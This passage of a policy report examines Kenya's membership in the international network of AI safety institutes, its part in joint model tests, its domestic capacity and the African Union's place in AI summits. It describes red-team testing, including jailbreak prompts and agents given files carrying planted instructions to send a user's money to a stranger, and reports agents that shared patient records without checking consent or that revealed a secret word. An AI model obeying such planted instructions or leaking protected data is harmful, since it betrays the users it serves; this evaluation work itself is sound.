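- **Energy and infrastructure:** principles and a playbook for efficient, resilient AI systems.

The governments committed to little in this text. They "take note of" most of these products, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without necessarily approving of it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a fairly short text. The governments named no sum of money, set no deadline, and accepted no duty to help one another.

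The Trusted AI Commons could be the most useful product for an African regulator. Shared benchmarks would save Botswana or Senegal from writing every test itself. But a ministry would still need computing power and staff with the skill to run the tests. Free tools would also not give a government early access to models.

The signatories supported training for public officials, wider AI literacy and better vocational education. Training officials matters for safety as well as growth, because a government needs people who understand AI to question a company's claims about its model.

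There is an economic case for putting access and skills first. The National cites International Monetary Fund estimates that up to 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Because exposure can bring disruption or higher productivity, a low-income country has a smaller share of jobs that AI could disrupt, but also a smaller share that could benefit, and it may lack the infrastructure to take advantage of those that could. These economic differences do not reduce the risk that a dangerous model poses to that country.

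AI companies made some of the more concrete offers in New Delhi. Besides the promise on languages, they agreed to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems, so that policymakers could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. These figures could help a labour ministry in Nairobi or Addis Ababa if the companies break them down by country. Nolan also reports that Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, but she gives no figure for Africa.

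The signatories in New Delhi did not settle what "access" to AI should mean. Nolan points out that they avoided the issue of how few countries and companies hold the computing power, data and know-how behind frontier models. The United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

Kratsios urged other countries to build their national AI capabilities on American technology. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, argued that every government and hospital needs control of the button that turns its AI on and off. An African government could follow either man's advice and still act in line with the Declaration, but if it followed Kratsios's, a foreign supplier might be able to switch off a system its hospitals relied on.

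## How did Kenya become the only African member of the network?

In September 2024, the US secretaries of state and commerce, Antony Blinken and Gina Raimondo, named ten initial members of the Network, and Kenya was the only African country among them. Blinken and Raimondo didn't explain the choice. The membership hasn't changed since.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

Raimondo announced the Network in May 2024 at the Seoul summit. Kenya had no part in the Statement of Intent agreed there, but it already had a connection with the US AI Safety Institute. Kenya and the United States had announced a partnership on AI, data flows and digital skills on 24 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's non-binding *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence,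 Facilitating Data Flows*, which sets out the partnership, is mostly about privacy rules, investment and training. But in it Raimondo and Eliud Owalo, Kenya's ICT minister, also agreed to look at "potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

A month later President William Ruto made a state visit to Washington. *A New Chapter in U.S.-Kenya Relations Links Silicon Valley and Silicon Savannah* (Munga, 2024) described technology cooperation as the core of the visit. On 23 May, two days after the leaders' session at Seoul, the *Joint Statement by President Biden and President William Ruto of Kenya* (Biden and Ruto, 2024) said the two governments intended to set up a Strategic Dialogue on AI. Biden also planned to designate Kenya a Major Non-NATO Ally, a security status that no sub-Saharan country had held before.

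*U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024) listed the initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the Statement of Intent but were not on the list. CSIS wrote that Kenya would "instead" be the final member, which makes it sound as though Kenya took their place, but the U.S. announcement does not mention a replacement. Germany and Italy are represented through the European Union, but so is France, which is also a member itself.

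The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, represented the country. He called Kenya a "founding member", which is fair, since it took part in the launch. In their mission statement, the members affirmed the Seoul Statement of Intent, so Kenya endorsed a text that other governments had agreed without it.

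The meeting was mostly technical and covered the risks of synthetic content (AI-made images, audio and text), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment. The U.S. Department of Commerce also reported on the Network's first joint testing exercise, in which several members test the same model by a shared method. Experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the exercise. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are errors a model makes about material it has been given. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, which is a problem for governments that hope to rely on each other's tests.

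Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The contributing governments were Australia, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was not a funder.

The United States kept some of the most sensitive work within its own government. It used the occasion to announce a taskforce of US agencies, including the National Security Agency, to test models for risks such as weapons development and cyberattacks. Kenya did not gain a place on that taskforce by joining the Network.

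Thigo's remarks at the launch reveal little about what Kenya wanted from its seat. He warned of "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", and the US fact sheet has nearly the same phrase. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* quotes a statement to the plenary that closely follows the Network's description of itself. Thigo was franker in an interview for Citizen Digital's *The cyberspace and AI*, where he said that Kenya was "not a creator of AI" and didn't own big infrastructure but had a part in making AI safe.

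### Why Kenya?

Kenya's good relations with the United States are the best-documented explanation. The April statement shows that the two governments had discussed working with the US institute five months before the list came out, and the state visit shows how close they had become.

A joint statement and a willing ministry do not explain why Kenya joined the network and Nigeria did not, since Nigeria was at least as strong a candidate by those measures. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce issued a nearly identical statement with Nigeria, under the same title and including the clause about the US institute. Nigeria also had a technical body to offer as a counterpart, the National Center for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, while the Kenyan statement names no such body. Both countries had endorsed the same texts at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Unlike Nigeria, Kenya had the state visit,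 the planned dialogue on AI and the alliance status. These may have tipped the decision, but no official has said so publicly.

Kenyan media and commentators tend to credit Thigo. The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list* attributes Kenya's membership to his leadership. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* argues this at greater length. Ruto appointed Thigo as tech envoy in March 2024, in what Opoku calls the first post of its kind in Africa. The appointment gave Kenya someone who understood both diplomacy and technology. Thigo already sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Kenya had co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

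This is plausible, and having an envoy must have made it easier for Kenya to turn up and take part. But Opoku is arguing from the order of events. He cites no American official who mentioned the envoy, and by his own count five other Africans sat on the UN body. The April agreement that foresaw work with the US institute also came from Owalo's ministry, not from Thigo's office. (Opoku runs an index of African AI governance and argues that other countries should build institutions like Kenya's, so the story suits him rather well.)

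The founders may also have wanted an African member. In the September announcement, the members said it was important to share AI's benefits equitably around the world, and a list of only rich economies would have seemed inconsistent with that. CSIS argued shortly before the launch that developing countries could point out risks that the existing members and their companies had missed. This doesn't prove that anyone set out to find an African country, and it wouldn't explain why they picked Kenya over Nigeria or Rwanda.

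The most likely explanation is that the US government wanted at least one developing country on the list and turned to the African government it was working with most closely that year. This is an inference, and a single former official's recollection could disprove it.

Kenya's documented route into the Network was bilateral, through the United States. This doesn't quite fit how some Kenyans describe their country's diplomacy. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* describes a strategy of working through multilateral forums, where small countries have more influence than in bilateral dealings with major powers.

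### What membership involves

Kenya had no AI safety institute when it joined, but the Network's description of its members also covered other government offices. In September 2024 the US government had said that each member would send experts from its institute or an "equivalent government-backed scientific office". By the launch in November the wording was looser. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described members as institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation", which could include an office with no scientists.

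Like Kenya, Australia joined without clearly saying whether it would set up an institute, according to CSIS. The members nevertheless went on to call themselves "technical organisations", a term that doesn't fit an envoy's office well.

They planned to work together in four areas:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** agreeing on good practice, possibly through joint exercises and by sharing the results of national tests.
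- **Guidance:** finding common approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development, so that more of them can take part in the science.

All four are plans, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member that ran no tests would not be in breach. The mission statement sets no membership fee, no minimum staff or budget, and no procedure for admitting or expelling a country. The US fact sheet left governance, structure and the frequency of meetings for the members to discuss in San Francisco.

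Membership isn't free, though. CSIS points out that cooperation takes staff time and expertise, and possibly money.

The members also had not settled how to make decisions. According to CSIS, before the launch they had equal standing by default, and either acted by consensus or let each member opt in. CSIS wanted to give more say to members that contributed more, with the United States and the United Kingdom in the lead and members such as Kenya and Australia in more specialised roles. The equal arrangement is clearly better for Kenya, because it would struggle to outspend any other member.

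CSIS also suggested requiring future applicants to show a minimum level of expertise and capacity, because a small group of specialists can move faster than a large group in which many members have little to add. Kenya might well have failed such a test in 2024. If the members adopted one now, most other African governments would have to meet a requirement that Kenya never faced.

The Network's membership lists name countries but not the offices that represent them, so it is not entirely clear which Kenyan body holds the seat. In practice it appears to be Thigo's office, which Opoku places within both the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. The Internet Governance Forum's biography *Ambassador Philip Thigo*, which includes a 2026 award, still lists him as Special Envoy. The ICT ministry is the obvious alternative because it made the agreement with the US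 Department of Commerce, and one of its officials was Kenya's nominee to the panel advising Yoshua Bengio's report.

### The change of name in San Diego

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and replaced "safety institutes" in the Network's title with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had been the first chair. The UK government did not explain how a coordinator differs from a chair.

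MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasized that the network had dropped "safety" from its name. The Trump administration had already removed the word from the US institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 as part of a turn away from safety, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The UK's institute now has "security" in its name instead. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the network's change more favorably, as a long-term commitment to rigorous and comparable ways of evaluating capabilities and risks.

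CADE has a point, because evaluation was always central to the Network, and members can still measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, whatever they call that work. But the purpose had shifted, at least for the United States. TIME reported that at the 2024 launch, Raimondo warned against advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences. By February 2026, the US centre was taking part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

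The practical loss for Kenya is that inclusion has become less prominent in the network. In 2024 it was one of four areas of work, and the one where a country with few testers could most easily contribute. In the December 2025 announcement, the members mentioned sharing good practice but did not list inclusion as a separate area. The network is now devoted to measurement, so it depends most on the members that can do that work.

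The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight areas of agreement after the San Diego meeting. Most concern method, such as stating what a test is for and reporting it so that others can repeat it. The last is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard may work differently depending on where and how people use the system. Kenya can offer knowledge of languages and cultures that the better-funded members may lack, provided it can find people to design and run the tests.

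### Meetings and membership in 2026

The members planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and gathered in Seoul in mid-2026, alongside another research conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as in September 2024. India had not joined, although it hosted the 2026 summit. The United States was still a member after a change of president and policy.

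In Seoul the members presented their first guidance document, written mainly for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and record and debug a test. The document is public, so a regulator in Ghana can use it as freely as one in Kenya, but membership gives Kenya a chance to influence the next one.

Three members, not including Kenya, also published papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. Such testing is relevant to the deployment risks that concern many African writers, because a health ministry that buys a chatbot needs to know how the finished product behaves with its own patients. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for dangerous details such as data on biological weapons.

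The French paper may be the most useful for a country in Kenya's position. It advises evaluators with little time, computing power or expertise to start from the decision that a test is meant to inform, and to run tests that need few resources before deciding whether to test in more depth.

The members plan to focus next on agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This is less convenient for Kenya because testing an agent usually means building a realistic environment for it to work in, which takes more engineering than asking a chatbot a list of questions.

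Other African governments may eventually gain some influence through the United Nations. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the Network with the UN's scientific panel on AI, so that a wider range of countries helps decide what evaluators measure. All 193 UN members, including the 53 African countries outside the Network, set up that panel.

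## What has Kenya contributed to the network, and with what capacity at home?

Kenya has contributed language expertise and a small set of test tasks to the Network's joint testing exercises. It is recorded as taking part in the second and third of the three exercises published by October 2026, but no published source shows Kenyan staff running a model in any of them. At home, a small team works under the name "Kenya AISI", but as of September 2026 a national safety institute had only been proposed in a draft policy.

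| Exercise | Subject | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | One model's knowledge and accuracy, partly in 14 languages | None |
| Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Two models' safeguards in ten languages | Judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili |
| Exercise on AI agents, July 2025 | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, plus a separate strand on hacking | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated, judged and analysed the Kiswahili material; helped analyse the hacking results |

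*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) lists what each member did in all three exercises, based on the published records. In the pilot, the United States tested the model in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Kiswahili (Swahili) or Yoruba. No African institution has a documented role in that analysis. The pilot's report names only the three leading countries and mentions "input" from the others, so Kenya may have commented on the plans.

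### The multilingual exercise

In the second exercise, members tested whether models' built-in safeguards still work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download and run. The full English set had 699 prompts from public collections, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Translating them into nine other languages produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

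Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models, and a third AI model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. People fluent in each language also judged the answers, and their verdict counted when it differed from the third model's. Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili chapter of the report.

On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 74 per cent of the other's. In Kiswahili, the two models were up to 31 percentage points apart, depending on the type of harm. Jailbreaks were a particular weakness, and at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably in Kiswahili, as in Japanese and Korean.

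A Kenyan bank or hospital choosing between these two models can't tell from the report which one did better, because the results are anonymised. Kenya's team may know, since the Japanese team mentions that the people judging the answers could see which model had produced each one.

The Kenyan chapter gives examples but no percentages, so it doesn't show how common each problem was. In one example, a model's answer included a refusal to reveal a secret word and then the word itself. Another model's answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the AI judge recorded that it had not refused. Models answered some Kiswahili questions in English and repeated a few questions back.

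Despite such mistakes, the AI judge appeared to do well in Kiswahili overall. Kiswahili was not among the six languages in which it disagreed with the human judges more than 5 per cent of the time. But according to the Japanese team, the human judges could see the AI's verdicts while reaching their own, and this may have increased agreement between the two.

### The exercise on AI agents

In the third exercise, Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first strand, which tested two unnamed models, one larger and one smaller, as agents. Each model received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for sending email, and decided which to use. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models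 judged the results, and human judges again made the final decisions.

The tasks came in three types. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In the second, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the task and ignored the instruction. In the third, the request was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as sending a document when two contacts had the same name. An agent could pass by asking which contact the user meant.

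Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, about an eighth of the total, and the tools to go with them. They covered matters such as phishing and impersonation. Kenya's team also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, judged the agents' work and analysed the results. The pass rates in Kiswahili were:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 64 | 39% | 19% |
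| Harmful request, sensitive information | 29 | 21% | 0% |
| Planted instruction, fraud | 13 | 100% | 0% |
| Planted instruction, sensitive information | 25 | 68% | 48% |
| Harmless but easy to mishandle | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| **All tasks** | **156** | **51%** | **20%** |

The smaller model did not properly refuse any of the 29 harmful requests involving sensitive information. The larger one did better, but it sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether patients had consented, which would be a legitimate concern for a Kenyan hospital.

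These figures need some care because the testers ran each task only once and some categories are tiny. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work, so some failures showed incompetence rather than dangerous behaviour. Kenya's team found that many tasks on sensitive information failed for technical reasons, such as a missing file.

These agents were also about as safe in Kiswahili as they were on average across all nine languages, where the larger model passed about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent. Kenya's team saw the gap between the two models as a sign that their safety differs across languages. But the gap was widest in English, which suggests that the smaller model was worse overall.

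However, the AI judges were unusually unreliable in Kiswahili, disagreeing with the Kenyan judges about 40 per cent of the time. (The Kiswahili chapter gives slightly different figures in different places, so this one is approximate.) Only Telugu and Hindi had similarly high rates. Disagreement was much higher than in the multilingual exercise, perhaps partly because the organisers this time kept the AI verdicts off the main sheet that the human judges filled in. The tasks were also harder to judge.

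Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another because people are slow and expensive. Without fluent speakers to review the checking model's judgments, nobody would have known that it was wrong so often in Kiswahili. This is the best evidence that Kenya's participation mattered. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, an earlier publication by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, similarly noted that human expertise had helped to identify errors in the automated results.

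In the hacking strand, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran the tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. The analysts checked whether settings such as how much text an agent could produce affected the results, and read records of the agents' work for signs that an agent had repeated the same steps or given up too soon.

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, praise the Kiswahili work on agents as methodologically serious. But they warn that people who hear that a national institute has tested Kiswahili may conclude that AI is known to be safe in that language, when the work did not cover harmful content or jailbreaks. The earlier multilingual exercise did, but only for two models that newer ones have since overtaken. Neither exercise covered the deployment risks that Orembo lists, such as digital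 identity schemes that citizens can't refuse and automated welfare systems that allow no appeal.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design (what counts as harm, which tasks to set and how to score the answers) from control over the resources it runs on, including computing power, money and access to the models. Kenya's share of control over design grew between February and July 2025. Apart from the countries leading the exercise on agents, only Kenya and France wrote new tasks for it. As far as the records show, Kenya did not gain a larger share of control over resources. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guide.

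Kenya was one of four members that contributed substantially to the design of the exercise without leading it, and the only one of the four that did not also run models. Adan and colleagues class Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", their term for projects in which Africans supply labour, data or limited ideas while outsiders control the rest.

That label seems too harsh here. The Kenyan contributors are named as authors of both reports, and their tasks brought in regional risks that the exercise would otherwise have lacked. Canada, a much richer country, also has no record of running models in any of the exercises, so the members may simply have divided up the work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that the reports may describe the leading countries' work more fully than that of the others, so some roles may have gone unreported.

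Suppose Kenya's health ministry wanted to know whether a newer model handles patient records more safely in Kiswahili. Under this division of work, it would need to find computing power and access to the model, or wait for the Network to study the same question.

The first of these may be less of an obstacle for simple tests. The prompts and scoring methods from the multilingual exercise are public, and both models can be downloaded. Adan and colleagues also describe African projects that managed with modest equipment. South African universities built and tested a collection of tweets in five languages using their own computers and some paid cloud services, without outside funding. In Uganda, Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors for a speech recognition study. Repeating the multilingual exercise in Kiswahili probably wouldn't take far more computing power than these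 projects used, though testing a frontier agent would.

### Does Kenya have a safety institute?

Sources disagree on whether Kenya has an AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues write that Kenya AISI has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. iAfrica (2026) reports that a Kenya AI Safety Institute does not exist yet, and that the draft AI policy proposes one to test systems and classify their risks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety (2025)* says the other nine members have dedicated institutes, which implies that Kenya had none in August 2025.

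These accounts are probably compatible. The Network accepts government offices as well as institutes, and "Kenya AISI" in its testing reports refers to the team that took part. The most likely explanation is that this team exists but an institute with a formal role in government is still only planned.

The team appears to be small. Adan and colleagues estimate, from the order of the authors' names, that four people from Kenya worked on each report, and the same four names appear on both. The same method gives 14 authors from Australia and 12 from Singapore for the report about agents. A list of authors doesn't show how much time anyone spent, but it would be surprising if four people could write tasks, translate and judge hundreds of results, and also build a testing laboratory.

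Australia, like Kenya, joined the Network without a clear plan for an institute, but it ran its own tests in both exercises. For the multilingual exercise, it used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). So a country can do the work without an institute if it has a public research body with the right staff and computers.

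Kenya has some expertise outside government that it could use in a similar way. Adan and colleagues, researchers linked to Qhala, the Kenyan company that also commented on the International AI Safety Report, examined a set of medical test questions published by OpenAI. They criticised it for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western assumptions about medical care, and proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines. They note that they did not test any models. The Standard reports that Laban Ayiro, the vice chancellor of Daystar University, a private institution, has urged the government to involve private universities in AI research and argues that they have the infrastructure and skills.

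### The strategy, the policy and the sandbox

The Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030 sets the government's general direction, but a national AI policy would have to settle which body tests AI systems. The safety institute depends on that policy, which Britain has helped fund the drafting of. Reports conflict on how far the policy has got.

iAfrica wrote in September 2026 that the draft was already in public consultation and that an AI Bill was before Parliament. That same month, Emmanuel Kata, the secretary of the government's ICT Security Directorate, put the policy at an earlier stage. He told a meeting at Daystar that officials were still validating the draft, and that the public would have its say only after the Principal Secretary and the Cabinet Secretary had approved it. Kata is closer to the process, so his account is probably the more accurate one, although officials may have consulted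 some groups informally before then.

If he is right, the proposal for an institute still had to go through two senior officials and the public, and then get funding. Parliament could pass the AI Bill before the government adopts the policy meant to guide it. Ayiro worried about who would be consulted, saying that a hall full of people who knew nothing about AI would produce only "obvious answers".

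The Communications Authority, Kenya's telecommunications regulator, has a regulatory sandbox that is easier to use in the meantime. It lets companies try out new services under official supervision. This can help with deployment risk because the regulator sees how a product works with Kenyan customers. But the sandbox doesn't give the regulator the staff or computers to test a frontier model, and the developers of such models are mostly abroad.

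### The agreements of September 2026

On 17 September, while the policy was still moving through the ministry, Thigo, the Special Envoy on Technology, said that Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) names Australia and the United Kingdom, which are also members of the Network, among them. The initiative focuses particularly on children, one of the topics of a session between Presidents Ruto and Macron at the France-Africa summit in Nairobi. Capital FM gives no date for signing and no details of what governments would promise.

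Four days later, Ruto joined leaders and representatives from 20 countries in a statement calling for stronger international oversight of advanced AI. Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026) lists the leaders of Australia, Canada, South Africa and the Netherlands among the other signatories. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed safety protocols, and said that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control".

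This statement may well be separate from the declaration that Thigo had promised. Australia was involved in both, but Radio Generation doesn't connect them, and its account of the statement concerns human control and does not mention children.

On 22 September, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on skills, research, AI in public services, and AI safety and evaluation. Talks had begun in June, iAfrica reports, and Thigo had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Silicon Valley. Elizabeth Kelly, who signed for the company, was director of the US AI Safety Institute when the Network was launched, so she and Thigo had both been involved in the Network from the start.

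The declaration provides for future pilots, training programmes and research with Kenyan institutions. It came with no announcement of money, computing power, tools or a timetable. Thigo told reporters that the partnership would strengthen Kenya's capacity "to participate in the evaluation and governance of these technologies". Kenya's government has no computing power of its own for testing, so the most valuable thing Anthropic could offer would be access to its models and the means to test them. Neither iAfrica nor Radio Generation reports such a promise.

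The agreement also raises a question of independence. iAfrica points out that the proposed institute would normally do the safety work, which for now runs through an agreement with a company the institute would eventually have to supervise. Adan and colleagues discuss a related problem. Evaluators who rely on a company's resources may avoid findings that could put their future access at risk. The agreement hardly creates that pressure yet because it comes without resources, but it might if it succeeds.

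Kenya might still want Anthropic's cooperation. Earlier that month, the company had disclosed that someone in Kenya was using Claude to write political posts, 50 at a time, ahead of the 2027 election. The posts praised a cabinet minister and claimed that the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and concluded that the posts had not reached genuine users. It could detect this activity because it can see how people use Claude. Even a Kenyan institute with excellent testers would not have had that information unless the company shared it.

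### Influence and capacity

Some Kenyan coverage presents all this as growing influence. The Standard credits Kenya with moving from using AI to shaping the rules for it, and cites the resolution on AI and the environment that Kenya steered through the United Nations Environment Assembly in December 2025. The resolution was a real achievement, but a limited one, because Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had the references to AI's use of water and energy removed, and these were arguably its most important part. The newspaper also wrongly names Kenya, instead of Zambia, as the country that led the negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact with Sweden.

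Thigo has also become more ambitious in how he describes Kenya. When the Network launched, he said Kenya was "not a creator of AI". By 2026 he was describing it as moving from "merely a user to a creator of technology".

The opposing view is that Kenya has signed more agreements than it can follow up. iAfrica counts eight AI companies that Kenya has engaged with in a few months, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The Principal Secretary for Foreign Affairs signed the agreement with Anthropic, and at the same UN meeting the foreign minister signed a five-year framework on data and AI with the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Each partner will want someone in Nairobi to answer emails, attend workshops and run pilots, and the obvious candidates for safety testing work are the same few people. iAfrica is more sympathetic, and sees the range of partners as deliberate and as support for Kenya's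 ambition to produce AI talent instead of just being a market for AI products.

On the evidence so far, Kenya's diplomacy is ahead of its technical capacity. Kenya has a seat in the Network, a presidential signature on a statement about oversight and an agreement on evaluation, but no documented test that it has run itself. The diplomacy did let Kenya take part, and within eight months of the launch Kenyan staff went from having no recorded role to writing part of an international test. If the government had waited until it had a fully equipped institute, it would have missed both exercises, and Kiswahili might have been tested without any Kenyans, as it was in the pilot.

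More worryingly, this progress seems to have stalled. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so Kenya's technical work in the Network was more than a year old when its diplomats signed the agreements of September 2026.

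## Where does the African Union stand in this diplomacy?

The African Union has had only a small part in the summits. Its Commission signed the Paris statement in February 2025. But the African Union is not on the official lists from Bletchley Park, Seoul or New Delhi and is not a member of the Network, whereas the European Union is on every list and is a member. The African Union has a continental AI strategy and has been working on a common African position on AI since 2024, but there was no public sign by December 2026 that it had adopted that position.

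| Text or body | European Union | African Union Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration and testing statement, 2023 | On both lists | – |
| Seoul leaders' and ministers' texts, 2024 | On all lists | – |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Signed | – |
| The Network | Member | – |

### One signature, at Paris

The UK expected the African Union's human rights body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, at the Bletchley summit, though the Commission doesn't negotiate for governments. It had taken an early interest in one of the summit's main concerns, human control of AI. In 2021 it adopted a resolution that called on member states to maintain that control and make it a principle of human rights law, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024).

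It is unclear whether South Korea invited the African Union Commission in 2024, whether India invited it in 2026, or whether the Commission attended in New Delhi without signing.

At the Paris summit, infrastructure commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid spoke for the Union. She called for investment in high-performance computing and skilled people, and for data to "flow freely" with respect for privacy. She warned that badly designed systems can perpetuate inequalities, and she called preserving African languages and traditions a crucial ethical issue. These are concerns about development and deployment risk. The African Union's account of her remarks contains nothing about weapons or loss of control, or about the Commission signing the summit's statement.

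The same account lists Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, among the leaders at the opening session. A commissioner about to leave office represented the African Union. This may be partly because the African Union's Commission was changing leadership, and it had a new chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, by March.

### Who can speak for the Union?

The African Union Commission and the European Commission have very different powers. The European Commission proposes laws, and those that the European Parliament and the member governments adopt as regulations apply directly in all 27 EU countries. It also enforces part of the EU's AI Act itself, through its AI Office. A company such as OpenAI that wants to sell in Europe therefore has a legal reason to answer the AI Office's questions, but it has no comparable reason to answer the African Union Commission's.

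The African Union Commission can draft a strategy, but it can't make governments follow it. According to the African Union's text, member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for putting the AI strategy into effect, by writing and carrying out national strategies. The Union normally makes binding rules through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. Ratification can take a long time. The Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, in 2014, but it didn't enter into force until June 2023. A year later, the Union's Peace and Security Council was still appealing to governments to ratify it.

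The Europeans also coordinated better. They agreed beforehand to endorse the Paris text, and all 27 governments signed it, compared with seven of the African Union's 55 members. Legal powers don't fully explain the difference at the summits, because signing a non-binding statement doesn't require the power to make law.

To speak for the whole continent, the Commission needs a position that governments have agreed. This usually takes three steps:

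1. A political body asks the Commission for a text. It may be the Assembly of heads of state, the Executive Council of ministers, or the Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 member states that deals with conflict.
2. The Commission drafts it with experts and consults governments and regional organisations.
3. The political body considers the draft and adopts it, sends it back or leaves it.

The AI strategy went through a similar, slow process. In 2019 the Union's communications ministers asked for a working group to study, among other things, a "common African stance on AI". The ministers approved an outline of the strategy in November 2023, the same month as the Bletchley summit. The Executive Council then told the Commission to write the full version and adopted it in Accra in July 2024.

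The African Union Commission had no agreed AI strategy to present at Bletchley or Seoul. This may have made the hosts less likely to consider inviting it, although the EU's AI Act wasn't yet law at the time of Bletchley either.

The Commission now has something close to a mandate. The strategy recommends that it "coordinate and lead" African participation in multilateral talks and in debates about the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". This surprisingly direct reference to the most extreme model risks gives the Commission a basis for asking to attend a safety summit. It does not set out what the Commission should argue there, so the strategy also proposes workshops to agree on African positions before major events, and a coordination mechanism led by the Commission. Only some African countries signed in New Delhi, and the Commission did not, which suggests that governments had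 not agreed on an approach to that summit.

### Safety in the continental strategy

The strategy is mainly about development. About nine of its 63 pages explain how to get the most benefit from AI in areas such as farming, health and schools, and another seven cover data, skills and research. The section on AI safety and security takes up two pages. Page counts are a crude measure, and risk also comes up elsewhere, including in a list that covers bias, privacy, job losses, surveillance and the theft of indigenous knowledge.

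In the safety section, the Union first defines a safe and secure system as one that unauthorised or malicious people can't get into and that doesn't leak data. This is close to ordinary cybersecurity because it treats the AI system as the target of an attack. Testers of frontier models also want to know what harm a system can do when it is working normally and its user is authorised.

The section then widens to three groups of threats from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content:

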